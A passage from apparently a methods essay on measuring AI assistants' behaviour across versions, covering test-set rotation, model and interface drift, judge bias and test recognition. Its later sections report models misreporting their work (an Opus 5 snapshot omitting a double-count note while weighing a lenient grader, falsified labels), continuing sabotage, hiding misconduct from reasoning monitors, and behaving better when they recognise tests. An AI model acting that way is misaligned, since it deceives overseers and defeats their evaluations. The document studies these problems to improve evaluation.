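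Within each of the three sets, the autumn version of the assistant agrees less often than the spring version, by 10, 8 and 12 points. Because the sets differ in severity, using a different set each season would have misstated this change. With set B in spring and set C in autumn, the agreement rate would have fallen from 36 to 15 percent. With set C in spring and set B in autumn, it would have risen from 27 to 28 percent.

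The rival does better than the spring version on sets A and B but worse on set C. Perhaps set C contains more distressed users, whom the rival tends to humour. The usual calculation treats the three sets as a sample and, because there are only three, uses a large multiplier for the margin of error. It gives an average fall of 10 points between spring and autumn, with a 95 percent margin of 5 points either way. The rival's average advantage over the spring version is 4 points, with a margin of 21. Adding more sets would narrow the rival's margin, but adding more conversations to each set would hardly change it.

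Miller's warning that related questions are not separate evidence applies here too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes 1,500 Petri audits of each model, with 100 seeds for each of 15 failure modes, and notes that the scores cluster by failure mode. The tester also needs to repeat each situation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because, with only one, a tester cannot tell whether a surprising score reflects a particular model's reaction to a particular item or just noise.

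Failing to find a significant difference between two sets does not show that they are equivalent. With 100 conversations in each set and a rate of 30 percent, the 95 percent margin on the difference is about 13 points, so two quite different sets could easily show no significant difference. The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference is tolerable. To show that two sets agree within 5 points at the same rate, each would need at least 645 independent conversations, and more if the observed rates differed at all. At least one of the sets should come from a different ideation model, since a later round may have to switch models.

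### Stable rankings and stable rates

In the invented example, the spring and autumn versions rank in the same order on every set, although their rates change by 9 to 13 points between sets. The consistent order is enough to show that the assistant improved if the spring version can still be run on the autumn test. Otherwise the tester has to compare rates from different sets, which requires the rates to be stable across sets.

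A generated set can come close to a benchmark's scores without matching its ranking of models, or the reverse. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had five models each write a cheap substitute for each of two expensive coding benchmarks, then ran ten models, including three of the writers, on every substitute. One substitute missed the original scores by 3 points on average but put 43 percent of the pairs of models in the right order, worse than guessing. Another had the best rank correlation of the five substitutes for the same benchmark, 0.59, but its scores were on average 22 points too high. Six of the ten substitutes shrank the differences between models to less than half their original size. These tests measure coding ability and imitate an existing benchmark, so sets generated from a common seed might agree better.

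Bloom's own results support the conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 had the least self-preference bias of the four Claude models tested, but not that the order of the other three was stable. Gupta and colleagues ranked the models under different settings and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples in the seed, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they varied the reasoning effort of the models running the test. They describe the rankings as mostly robust to the number of examples and the length of the conversation. However, Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly all settings, and W would average about 0.7 if it always ranked as the least biased and the order of the other three were random each time.

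Models with similar scores are the most likely to swap ranks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of tests in which models carry out tasks, estimates that for many pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, the probability that the higher-ranked model is really better is near one half. Successive versions of an assistant may well be this close.

A change in the test can also raise one model's scores while lowering another's. In Slater and colleagues' sycophancy test, the assistant had to resist a user pressing for a bad change to some code. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, giving it the codebase lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's scores and raised Grok 4.5's. Access to the codebase had no consistent effect across all combinations of models, so a tester who looked only at the overall average might have considered tests with and without it interchangeable.

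A better auditor can remove the differences between models' scores. When Gautam and colleagues used a GPT-5 model as the auditor, it drove the scores of all the safe models so low that the gaps between them collapsed. Making every model fail is useful for discovering weaknesses, but the scores then can't be used to compare the models. Testers who upgrade their auditor each year could therefore miss real progress.

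### What people have to check

Two sets whose scores agree might both measure the same wrong thing, so people have to read some of the situations and conversations to check that they test the intended behaviour. Model judges are a doubtful substitute. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), two of them gave model-generated science benchmarks higher average ratings than human-curated ones in every field. The generated questions may have been better, or the judges may have favoured the way models write. Slater and colleagues' three judges hardly agreed on which audits were more realistic, though the researchers attribute this to the narrow range of the ratings.

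In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of checking for tests of ability. They had at least six models write questions in each field and gave all the questions to a common panel of at least ten models. The panel's ranking depended heavily on which model wrote the questions in some fields, but stayed similar in others. Automated checks removed about 11 percent of the 16,669 questions. Two people also rated a sample of about 150 for ambiguity, correct answers, solvability and format, and marked any fatal flaws. Models whose questions failed the checks more often also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, so a set can look difficult just because it is faulty.

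For a test of conduct, the readers would instead judge whether the user's messages are realistic, whether the assistant has a genuine opportunity to misbehave, and how hard the user pushes. They should not know which set a situation comes from. If they read 60 situations from a set and find none unrealistic, the true share of unrealistic ones is probably below 5 percent.

Checking coverage means comparing how often each kind of situation occurs in each set. Counting topics is not enough. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the ideation model in Bloom's experiment with political questions, the mix of topics hardly changed, but the political slant changed a great deal. In a sycophancy test, the readers would also need to count how many users are distressed, how many claim expertise and how many are right.

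## Recording which model and interface was tested

Even when readers can check every situation in a test, the tester may be wrong about which system answered. The product name "ChatGPT" identifies neither the model nor the interface, so two reports that use it may describe systems with different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), standing instructions or filters.

### Snapshots, aliases and apps

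Testers can reach a commercial model through a snapshot, an alias or a consumer app. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider says will not change, like the March and June versions of GPT-4 that Chen and colleagues compared in 2023. An alias may point to a different version in each round of testing. An app shows a product name, and the provider decides which model and instructions the app uses on a given day.

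According to *Version Drift*, an essay on how long AI evaluations stay valid, Google moves its "latest" Gemini aliases to each new release, OpenAI offers dated snapshots, and Anthropic distinguishes pinned names from older aliases that point to dated releases. One product name may also cover several models. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.2, for example, covers an Instant and a Thinking model.

A snapshot is the safest choice for comparisons over time, but it fixes only the model. The rest of the interface can still affect a test of false claims:

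| Part of the interface | Possible effect on agreement with false claims |
|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to be warm and supportive makes the assistant slower to contradict people |
| Tools | With web search, the assistant can look the claim up |
| Memory | A stored note that the user is a doctor makes the assistant defer on medical claims |
| Routing | The provider passes a distressed user's messages to a different model |
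| Sampling | At a low temperature, the assistant gives its likeliest answer almost every time |
| Reasoning effort | Longer reasoning can keep a learned tendency out of the answers, as in Kaplan's experiments |

Even with all of this held constant, replies can vary. According to the same essay, OpenAI describes reproducible output as a best effort, and Anthropic warns that identical requests can produce different replies even at a temperature of zero.

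### One API name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. The study used 14 opening messages, including one from a user who has slept two hours and thinks the lifts in his building stop at whatever floor he has in mind. Another model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting, open-minded user for 20 turns. The researchers ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in the ChatGPT app, which produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. In the app, research assistants pasted in the messages by hand, using new paid accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next.

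Two research assistants and a GPT-5 model graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the score is the average total per reply.

For GPT-5, the researchers used the API name gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. They ran their tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from mid-August for the same 14 openings from SpiralBench, a benchmark by co-author Sam Paech. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but more good than bad in October.

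Kirgis and colleagues describe the October imbalance as about equally large in the other direction, but that comparison relies on the model judge's grades. The human graders gave GPT-5 averages of 5.05 for good behaviour and 1.95 for bad in October, a ratio of only 2.6. The reversal is better supported than its size, though each round had just 14 conversations.

A change in the test is an unlikely explanation. The October tests reused much of SpiralBench's software, and GPT-4o's results through the API were about the same in both months. This comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o showed almost no good behaviour in October, so its score could hardly have dropped further if the test had become harsher. OpenAI had probably pointed the alias at a new version or changed something around the model, but the researchers could not tell which.

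They conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a system can change this much while its version stays the same. This goes too far, because an alias can stay the same while the version behind it changes. Their result is a good reason to test snapshots where they exist and to date every result from an alias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Apps can change even faster. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Anyone who chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT that week could have reached any of these systems:

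| Date in April 2025 | What ran under the name GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before Thursday 24 | The earlier version |
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | The earlier or the new version, during the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and most of Sunday 27 | The new version |
| From late Sunday 27 | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| From Monday 28, for about 24 hours | Either version, during the rollback |
| After the rollback | The earlier version |

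A tester who compared 23 April with 26 April would probably have found a large change, while one who compared 23 April with 30 April might have found none. A comparison of 26 April with early on 28 April might have shown an improvement due entirely to the new system prompt, which the tester could easily have mistaken for the effect of better training. Even the restored version may not have behaved exactly as before, because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced further work on the system prompts.

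OpenAI thinks several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, combined to cause the problem. One was a training signal that rewarded replies that users had given a thumbs-up. The company also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Before the launch, behaviour tests had generally looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy.

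OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same name. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it later promised to announce even subtle updates. Testers can compare the dates of their runs with OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which list changes to the app by day, but the notes may not include every new instruction or filter.

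### When the weights stay the same

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained of poor results for six weeks in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company found three causes in the product, and that neither the model weights nor the API had changed. One cause was that on 4 March the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the screen seemed to freeze during long reasoning.

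The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

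A tester using the API would have seen none of this. Even a tester using Claude Code would have missed the second bug if the harness ran each conversation without a break, since it appeared only after an hour's pause. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first either.

Faults in the machines that run a model can also change its replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted very unlikely words, such as Thai words in an answer to an English question. The third could remove the most likely next word from consideration, and Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

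The misrouting affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's platform from 5 August, and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock service it peaked at 0.18 percent. If a misrouted request made the assistant 30 percentage points more likely to agree with a false claim, the agreement rate would have been about 0.2 points too high in early August, 4.8 points too high in the worst hour, and less than 0.1 points too high on Bedrock. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault could have affected most of a long conversation.

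Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September, although the suspected fault dates from 25 August. A tester who had run Opus 3 between those dates would have needed a record of each request's time and access route to decide which requests to repeat.

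### Whether the provider serves the model it names

In all these cases a company was serving its own model. Testers who buy access from a company other than the developer also have to consider whether they are getting the advertised model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how outsiders might detect a provider that saves money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its weights less precisely.

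Most checks that use only the replies did poorly. Classifiers in earlier research had told different models apart about 98 percent of the time, but they did no better than guessing when Cai and colleagues compared models with their quantised copies. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could make it claim to be something else. A statistical comparison of many replies with samples from the genuine model worked better for large models, but for small ones it detected quantisation in fewer than a fifth of simulated trials. It is also less effective when a provider mixes genuine and substituted replies.

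Log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word, give stronger evidence, but not every provider reveals them. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely words at each step, while Anthropic's API did not return them.

Cai and colleagues also describe how a dishonest provider could recognise published questions, send those to the genuine model and give everyone else the cheap one. A fixed test would then show no change in any round. Fresh questions are harder to recognise, so they offer some protection against this as well as against contamination.

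Model substitution probably already affects published research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 unofficial resellers of model access used in 187 academic papers. An audit of three of them found inconsistent behaviour and, in some cases, signs that the model was not the one advertised. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), which audits ten commercial gateways, also found downgraded models. A tester should therefore name any company between the harness and the provider.

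Only the provider of a closed model has its genuine weights, so outsiders have no certain reference for comparison. They can compare new replies with saved ones, which may reveal a change but cannot show that the saved replies came from the advertised model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor with secret verification material check the reasoning summaries that users see, since many other methods need access that hosted services do not give.

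### A record for each run

Testers cannot rule out all these problems, but they can record enough detail for others to find the affected results later. *Version Drift* recommends publishing an identity record with every evaluation. The example below adds the time of day, region, exclusions and corrections. It describes an invented run that tests a fictional model, Orion 4, on 1,000 newly generated false claims.

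| Entry | Invented run |
|---|---|
| Exact identifier | orion-4-2026-08-14, a snapshot; every reply returned the same name |
| Access route | The provider's own API, no intermediary, account B |
| Date and time | 6 October 2026, 09:10 to 11:45 UTC |
| Region | Tester in Dublin; server location unknown |
| System prompt | Tester's own, stored in full; hash begins 9f3a61 |
| Tools | None; web search off |
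| Memory | None; new conversation for each claim |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; medium reasoning effort; at most 4,000 tokens per reply |
| Harness | Commit 4be81d2; up to two retries after a failed call |
| Test version | False claims, autumn fresh set, version 1.0 |
| Seed | Seed file version 3; generator snapshot and random seed in the harness log |
| Auditor | lyra-2-2026-05-02, same settings for every conversation |
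| Judge | vega-3-2026-06-20, rubric version 2 |
| Raw transcripts | All 1,000, with the time and token count of each reply |
| Exclusions | 12 conversations in which calls still failed after two retries |
| Corrections | 9 October: removed 6 claims that turned out to be true; agreement rate changed from 20.0 to 19.7 percent |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any edit produces a different code. If the system prompt is confidential, the tester can publish its hash to show that the prompt did not change between rounds. A commit identifies the exact version of the harness's code in the same way.

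Reporting the exclusions lets readers check how much the missing conversations could change the agreement rate. The assistant agreed with 198 of the 988 remaining claims. Including the 12 excluded conversations would put the rate between 19.8 percent, if it agreed in none of them, and 21.0 percent, if it agreed in all of them.

In Kaplan's test, the unaltered model's results on two rented servers differed by 2.8 points, but by 0.3 points when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. A tester who chose the exclusion rule after seeing the results could therefore have created or removed a difference of that size. Kaplan recorded the graphics card, the version of the software that ran the model and up to three retries after an empty reply.

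Readers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card need these details too. Its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol may come from a later version than Sol's launch scores, so each score needs an exact model identifier. The HealthBench correction belongs under settings and corrections. The interface also varied between the card's tests. OpenAI ran the tests with challenging prompts without the safeguards that surround the model in the product, but tested conduct towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on.

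For an app, the tester should record the name in the model menu instead of the snapshot, along with the app version, subscription, personalisation settings and account. The account matters because each one has its own memory and settings, and because the provider may treat users differently. OpenAI has trained Astra to become more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of jailbreaks may well be flagged, and would then be testing a more cautious assistant than most people use. OpenAI also tries new versions on small groups of users before launch, so a test account could be part of a trial.

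Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an account has a flag or is part of a trial. They also cannot see the weights, the provider's hidden instructions and filters, any quantisation, or the server that handled a request. "Unknown" is the right entry in these cases, and the tester may be able to fill it in after a later announcement from the provider.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a broader document in *Audit Cards*. It covers who the auditors are, how they were chosen and paid, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed the work. It also includes justifications, assumptions and limitations. The researchers scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they covered these points. The average score was 0.86 overall, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid.

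A run record cannot replace this information because, for example, it would not show that the provider had paid for the test. But an audit card may not identify the system precisely enough. "GPT-5, through the API, without access to its internals" would describe both the August and the October tests by Paech and by Kirgis and colleagues. Staufer and colleagues want auditors to state what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial new training or a change in the system's components, and a run record helps a reader decide whether that has happened.

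### Separating the model from the interface

A record shows that both the model and the interface changed between two rounds, but not how much each contributed. To find out, the tester has to run both models through both interfaces. Kirgis and colleagues did this in October 2025. Their human graders' scores for bad behaviour were:

| Bad behaviour per reply | API | ChatGPT app | App minus API |
|---|---|---|---|
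| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | −5.30 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | +0.31 |
| GPT-5 minus GPT-4o | −10.75 | −5.14 | |

Suppose a tester had run GPT-4o through the API in one round and GPT-5 in the app in the next. The score would have fallen by 10.44 points. With all four results, there are two ways to divide up that fall:

change the model first: −10.75 (model) + 0.31 (interface) = −10.44

change the interface first: −5.30 (interface) − 5.14 (model) = −10.44

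The new model therefore accounts for about half of the fall or for slightly more than all of it, depending on which change is counted first. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other. Moving from the API to the app made a large difference for GPT-4o and no clear difference for GPT-5.

The interaction is the difference between the two model effects, 5.61 points. Based on the published standard errors, its 95 percent margin of error is about 4.2 points either way, so it is unlikely to be chance. The evidence is weaker in percentage terms. GPT-5 scored 85 percent lower than GPT-4o through the API and 69 percent lower in the app, but with so few conversations, chance could explain that difference. Testers should decide whether to compare points or percentages before they see the results.

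The measured effect of the interface also depends on the length of the conversations. At first, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated conversations more through the API than in the app, but the gap narrowed and had closed after about 15 turns. A test using five-turn conversations would probably have found a larger effect, and one using 50-turn conversations a smaller effect.

These calculations assume that each model was the same in the app and the API. Kirgis and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that this was true. They also note that ChatGPT could route sensitive conversations to another model, with no sign that the API did the same, so the app's column may include replies from other models.

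Testers can make a cleaner comparison through the API, where they can run each of two model snapshots with each of two system prompts they wrote themselves. They should run the four combinations in random order within the same hours, so that a temporary fault does not affect only one of them. In an app, the provider may replace the model and its instructions on the same day, and outsiders can't then run the old model with the new instructions. If the old model stays available beside the new one for a few weeks, as often happens, testers should run both models through both the app and the API before the provider withdraws the old one.

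## How judges and test recognition distort a trend

A tester comparing two versions of an assistant can keep the questions, settings and interface the same and still report a change that never happened. The judge that scores the replies may treat the two versions differently. The newer version may also recognise tests more often, and behave better in them than it does with real users.

### Why a judge's mistakes often cancel out

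Kaplan argues that a judge can measure change without being more capable than the models it scores. The judge must understand the behaviour well enough to rate it, and the tester must use the judge in the same way for both versions. The judge's mistakes then affect both scores and cancel out when the tester subtracts one from the other.

Some algebra shows how far this is right. Suppose an assistant really agrees with a share p of the false claims. The judge catches a share s of these agreements and wrongly marks a share f of the other replies as agreements. The measured rate is

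s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s and f are the same for both versions, then

measured change = (s − f) × true change

A judge whose error rates stay constant makes real changes look smaller, but it cannot create a change where there is none. For example, a judge that catches 90 percent of agreements and wrongly marks 10 percent of other replies would report a 10-point fall as 8 points. In Kaplan's study, the model that scored medical answers caught only 77 percent of known harmful ones and never marked a correct one as harmful. When the copy of Qwen trained only on harmful advice ran with reasoning off, the scoring model marked 54 percent of its answers as harmful. If it missed harmful answers at the same rate there, the true figure was about 70 percent.

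Kaplan cites the null test as direct evidence that the judge's errors cancel. But both samples in a null test come from the same model, so s and f must be the same for both. The test therefore cannot show that s and f stay the same when the judge scores a new model.

### When the judge treats the new version differently

Suppose the assistant agrees with 30 percent of users' false claims in both the spring and autumn rounds. The spring version agrees bluntly, and the judge catches 90 percent of its agreements. The autumn version qualifies its agreement, and the same judge catches only 60 percent. The measured rate falls from 27 to 18 percent, although the actual rate has not changed.

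Reply length can have a similar effect. OpenAI warns that longer health advice can score higher because it has more chances to meet the grader's criteria. On HealthBench Professional, a test of advice for clinicians, OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below.

| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Change |
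|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 3,228 | 1,573 | −1,655 |
| Score before adjustment | 64.1 | 59.5 | −4.6 |
| Score adjusted for length | 60.5 | 60.8 | +0.3 |

The newer model is either clearly worse or about the same, depending on the adjustment for answer length. Neither score is simply right, because a longer answer may contain something a clinician needs. On the general HealthBench test, GPT-6 Sol's answers were shorter than those OpenAI had used to set the adjustment, so its adjusted fall of 3.8 points is hard to interpret.

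Kaplan's judge was weakest on replies that misunderstood the question, for example by answering about the user's situation instead of the model's own, but it still put them in the regular categories. When Kaplan excluded these replies, the large shifts remained, but two small shifts in Qwen, a 5-point improvement after training on correct medical advice and a 6-point decline after training on risky financial advice, could no longer be distinguished from chance. A new version that only misunderstands more questions could therefore seem to have changed its conduct.

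A judge might also favour replies that resemble its own. The main judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, is from the same family as one of the two tested models, Llama 3.1 8B, though Kaplan describes it as coming from a different family than either. Only Qwen is from a different family. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from another company, found the same large shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, so the shared family probably did not distort those results.

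Kaplan accepts that a judge cannot detect a change that occurs entirely in behaviour it does not measure. Suppose the judge marks only explicit agreement, and the autumn version has learned to help users build on a false claim without commenting on it. The agreement rate will fall, but just as many users will keep their false belief.

OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks raises a similar doubt. The monitor that flagged serious misconduct used the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that Astra's reasoning reveals misconduct less often than that of earlier models. Astra received fewer than half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models had behaved equally badly, the monitor must have been less than half as good at catching Astra's misconduct. That seems unlikely, because some serious misconduct, such as deleting data without approval, is visible in the actions themselves.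 But even a smaller drop in detection would make the improvement look larger than it was.

### Replacing the judge

A tester may have to replace the judge if its provider withdraws it, or may want to if a better one appears. Kaplan's study shows how a replacement can affect the results. Kaplan saved every reply, which the first judge had put into categories, and later had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rate many of them again on a scale from 1 to 7.

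The two judges agreed on the direction of every large shift in self-interest, but not on some smaller ones. After training on correct medical advice, Qwen with reasoning off scored 5 points better with the first judge but 0.14 of a scale point worse with DeepSeek. The first judge also missed a small decline in Llama that DeepSeek detected, and DeepSeek missed a change in how Qwen handled harmful requests. Chance may explain some of these disagreements, since DeepSeek scored only one of the two samples of replies. The first judge's inconsistency explains little, because it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time when it rescored 600 replies. Updates to an assistant will often produce small shifts, and the choice of judge could then determine whether the tester reports an improvement or a decline.

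To separate the judge's effect from the assistant's, the tester saves every reply with the conversation that led to it. While the old judge is still available, the tester has both the old and new judges score the replies from both versions of the assistant. People then label a random sample of replies from each version, without knowing which version wrote them or how the judges scored them. The tester separately reports the change under each judge, the effect of switching judges and the correction from the human labels.

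Suppose the old judge found agreement in 30 percent of 1,000 replies in spring, and the new judge finds it in 20 percent of 1,000 replies to the same claims in autumn. The old judge then scores the autumn replies, and the new judge scores the spring replies. People also label 300 replies from each version of the assistant.

| Agrees with false claims | Old judge | New judge | New judge, corrected by people |
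|---|---|---|---|
| Spring version | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Autumn version | 26% | 20% | 27% |
| Change in points | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Switching judges accounts for 6 points of the apparent 10-point fall. The other 4 points appear with either judge, but not in the human labels. In the spring sample, the new judge marks 72 of the 300 replies as agreeing and people mark 81, so the judge's rate is 3 points too low. In the autumn sample, the judge marks 60 and people again mark 81, so its rate is 7 points too low. Correcting for these errors gives 27 percent for both versions. The two judges agreed because both missed more of the autumn version's agreements.

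The corrected figures have their own margin of error. If the judge and the people disagree about 15 of the spring replies and 27 of the autumn ones, the labels alone leave a 95 percent margin of about 4 points either way, so the tester can say only that the improvement is unproven. Many studies have far fewer human labels. Kaplan labelled only 20 replies to check the first judge on self-interest and oversight, and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more. A sample that small would not reveal that a judge's error rate differed by a few points between versions.

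If the old judge is no longer available, the tester can still score the saved replies with the new one. This gives a fair comparison by the new standard but does not show how much of the earlier trend depended on the old judge. A tester who uses a freely downloadable judge can keep a copy and avoid the problem. Saved replies also let other people apply their own judges. Kaplan has published the score of every reply and offers researchers most of the text on request.

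### How recognising a test changes the score

A better judge does not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan considers this a more serious limit than the judge's blind spots. The measured rate of misconduct is then an average:

share of tests recognised × misconduct when it recognises them + share not recognised × misconduct when it does not

Suppose two versions of an assistant misbehave in 10 percent of situations that they take to be real and never in those they recognise as tests. If the older version recognises 10 percent of the test situations and the newer one 40 percent, the measured rate of misconduct falls from 9 to 6 percent. With real users, both versions misbehave 10 percent of the time. When a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like a contaminated one.

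Recognition can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks its environment is simulated may act carelessly. The UK AI Security Institute does not yet know how far Astra's suspicion of a simulation influenced its attacks in the institute's security exercise. Such a suspicion can do harm even when it is wrong. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they went beyond their assigned task.

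### Recognition in OpenAI's replayed tasks

OpenAI tried to make its replay as similar to real use as possible. The models wrote their turns with the software and system prompts they have in production. Another model simulated the responses of the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. Even so, the models' reasoning suggested recognition of a test more often than the original reasoning had. These are the rates for the 50,319 tasks in the comparison with GPT-6 Sol:

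| Who wrote the last turn | Reasoning suggests recognition of a test |
|---|---|
| Various models, in the original traffic | 0.75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the replay | 2.56% |
| GPT-6 Sol, in the replay | 4.76% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in the replay | 8.83% |

The original turns came from several models, so the higher rates in the replay may be due to the models as well as the simulation. This problem does not affect comparisons between the three replayed models, because all three faced the same tasks.

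The monitor flagged serious misconduct in 66 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns and 42 of GPT-6 Sol's, a fall of 36 percent. Because there were so few flags, the 95 percent interval is wide, running from a fall of about 6 percent to one of 57 percent. OpenAI then left out every task on which any of the three models had shown signs of recognising a test, which must have removed between 9 and 16 percent of the tasks. On the remaining tasks, GPT-6 Sol had about 37 percent fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6 Sol had been behaving well because it recognised the excluded tasks as tests, leaving them out should have narrowed the gap. In the same check, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol widened slightly, from 53 to 57 percent.

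These checks make it unlikely that stated recognition produced the improvement, but they cannot rule out unstated recognition. Suppose GPT-6 Sol is as prone to misconduct as its predecessor but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and the predecessor never recognises one. To receive 36 percent fewer flags, GPT-6 Sol would have to recognise about 36 percent of the tasks on which it would otherwise misbehave, more than seven times the rate its reasoning suggests. However, that rate is an average across all tasks, and the tasks that lead to misconduct may look more like tests than the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol committed serious misconduct on only about one task in 760. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports test recognition in the reasoning of about 6 percent of audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios.

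OpenAI puts more weight on a different check of the replay's realism. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one with Astra's simulated turn, and asked which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. The simulation is therefore fairly convincing to this model, but a newer model might detect flaws that an older one misses.

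### What models notice without mentioning it

Results from the UK AI Security Institute, published in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, suggest that models can detect much more than they mention. The institute gave the models simulated AI safety research to do. One test checked for unprompted sabotage, and another started each model partway through a transcript in which it had already begun to sabotage the work. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8 percent of runs of the first test and 2.8 percent of the second. But when asked to distinguish real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95 percent of the time.

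| Model | Tells real data from synthetic copies | Actively continues the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

Skill at spotting tests does not seem to explain the differences in behaviour across the table. In the last two rows, Opus 5 was better than Mythos 5 at spotting tests and also behaved better, but Opus 4.7 was the worst at telling the data apart and still rarely continued the sabotage. Five models are too few to be sure of this, and a model that can identify a synthetic copy when asked may not think about it otherwise. The institute says it cannot be confident that good results in its tests reflect how models behave in real use.

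Anthropic also looked for test recognition in the internal activity of an early snapshot of Opus 5, using a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions. One task was an expense audit whose instructions did not mention grading. The model noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice and planned, in its written reasoning, to include a note about the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the written reasoning never mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. If the translation is accurate, the model was taking a possible grader into account without saying so. Anthropic searched mainly transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the example does not show how common such cases are.

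There is less agreement on how much recognising a test changes behaviour. Anthropic describes the effects so far as modest, although Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo Research was more cautious about its tests of Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning also mentioned being in a test in a large share of Apollo's samples. For that reason, and because it had three days for testing, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

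Kaplan found no sign that test recognition had affected his results. Two model judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test, but the questions that looked most like tests shifted no less than the others. In another experiment, Kaplan put 100 earlier medical exchanges into the conversation before each question. Qwen's reasoning mentioned a test on 39 percent of the questions when the earlier answers were correct and on 75 percent when they were harmful, yet its self-interest scores differed by less than a point. However, Qwen's score was already so close to the maximum that recognising a test could hardly have raised it, which weakens this evidence.

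Kaplan's first word list for counting mentions of being tested also picked up cases in which the model was only "evaluating" its options, so he replaced it with a narrower one. A tester who changed the word list between rounds could create a false trend in test recognition.

### Whether new or real situations help

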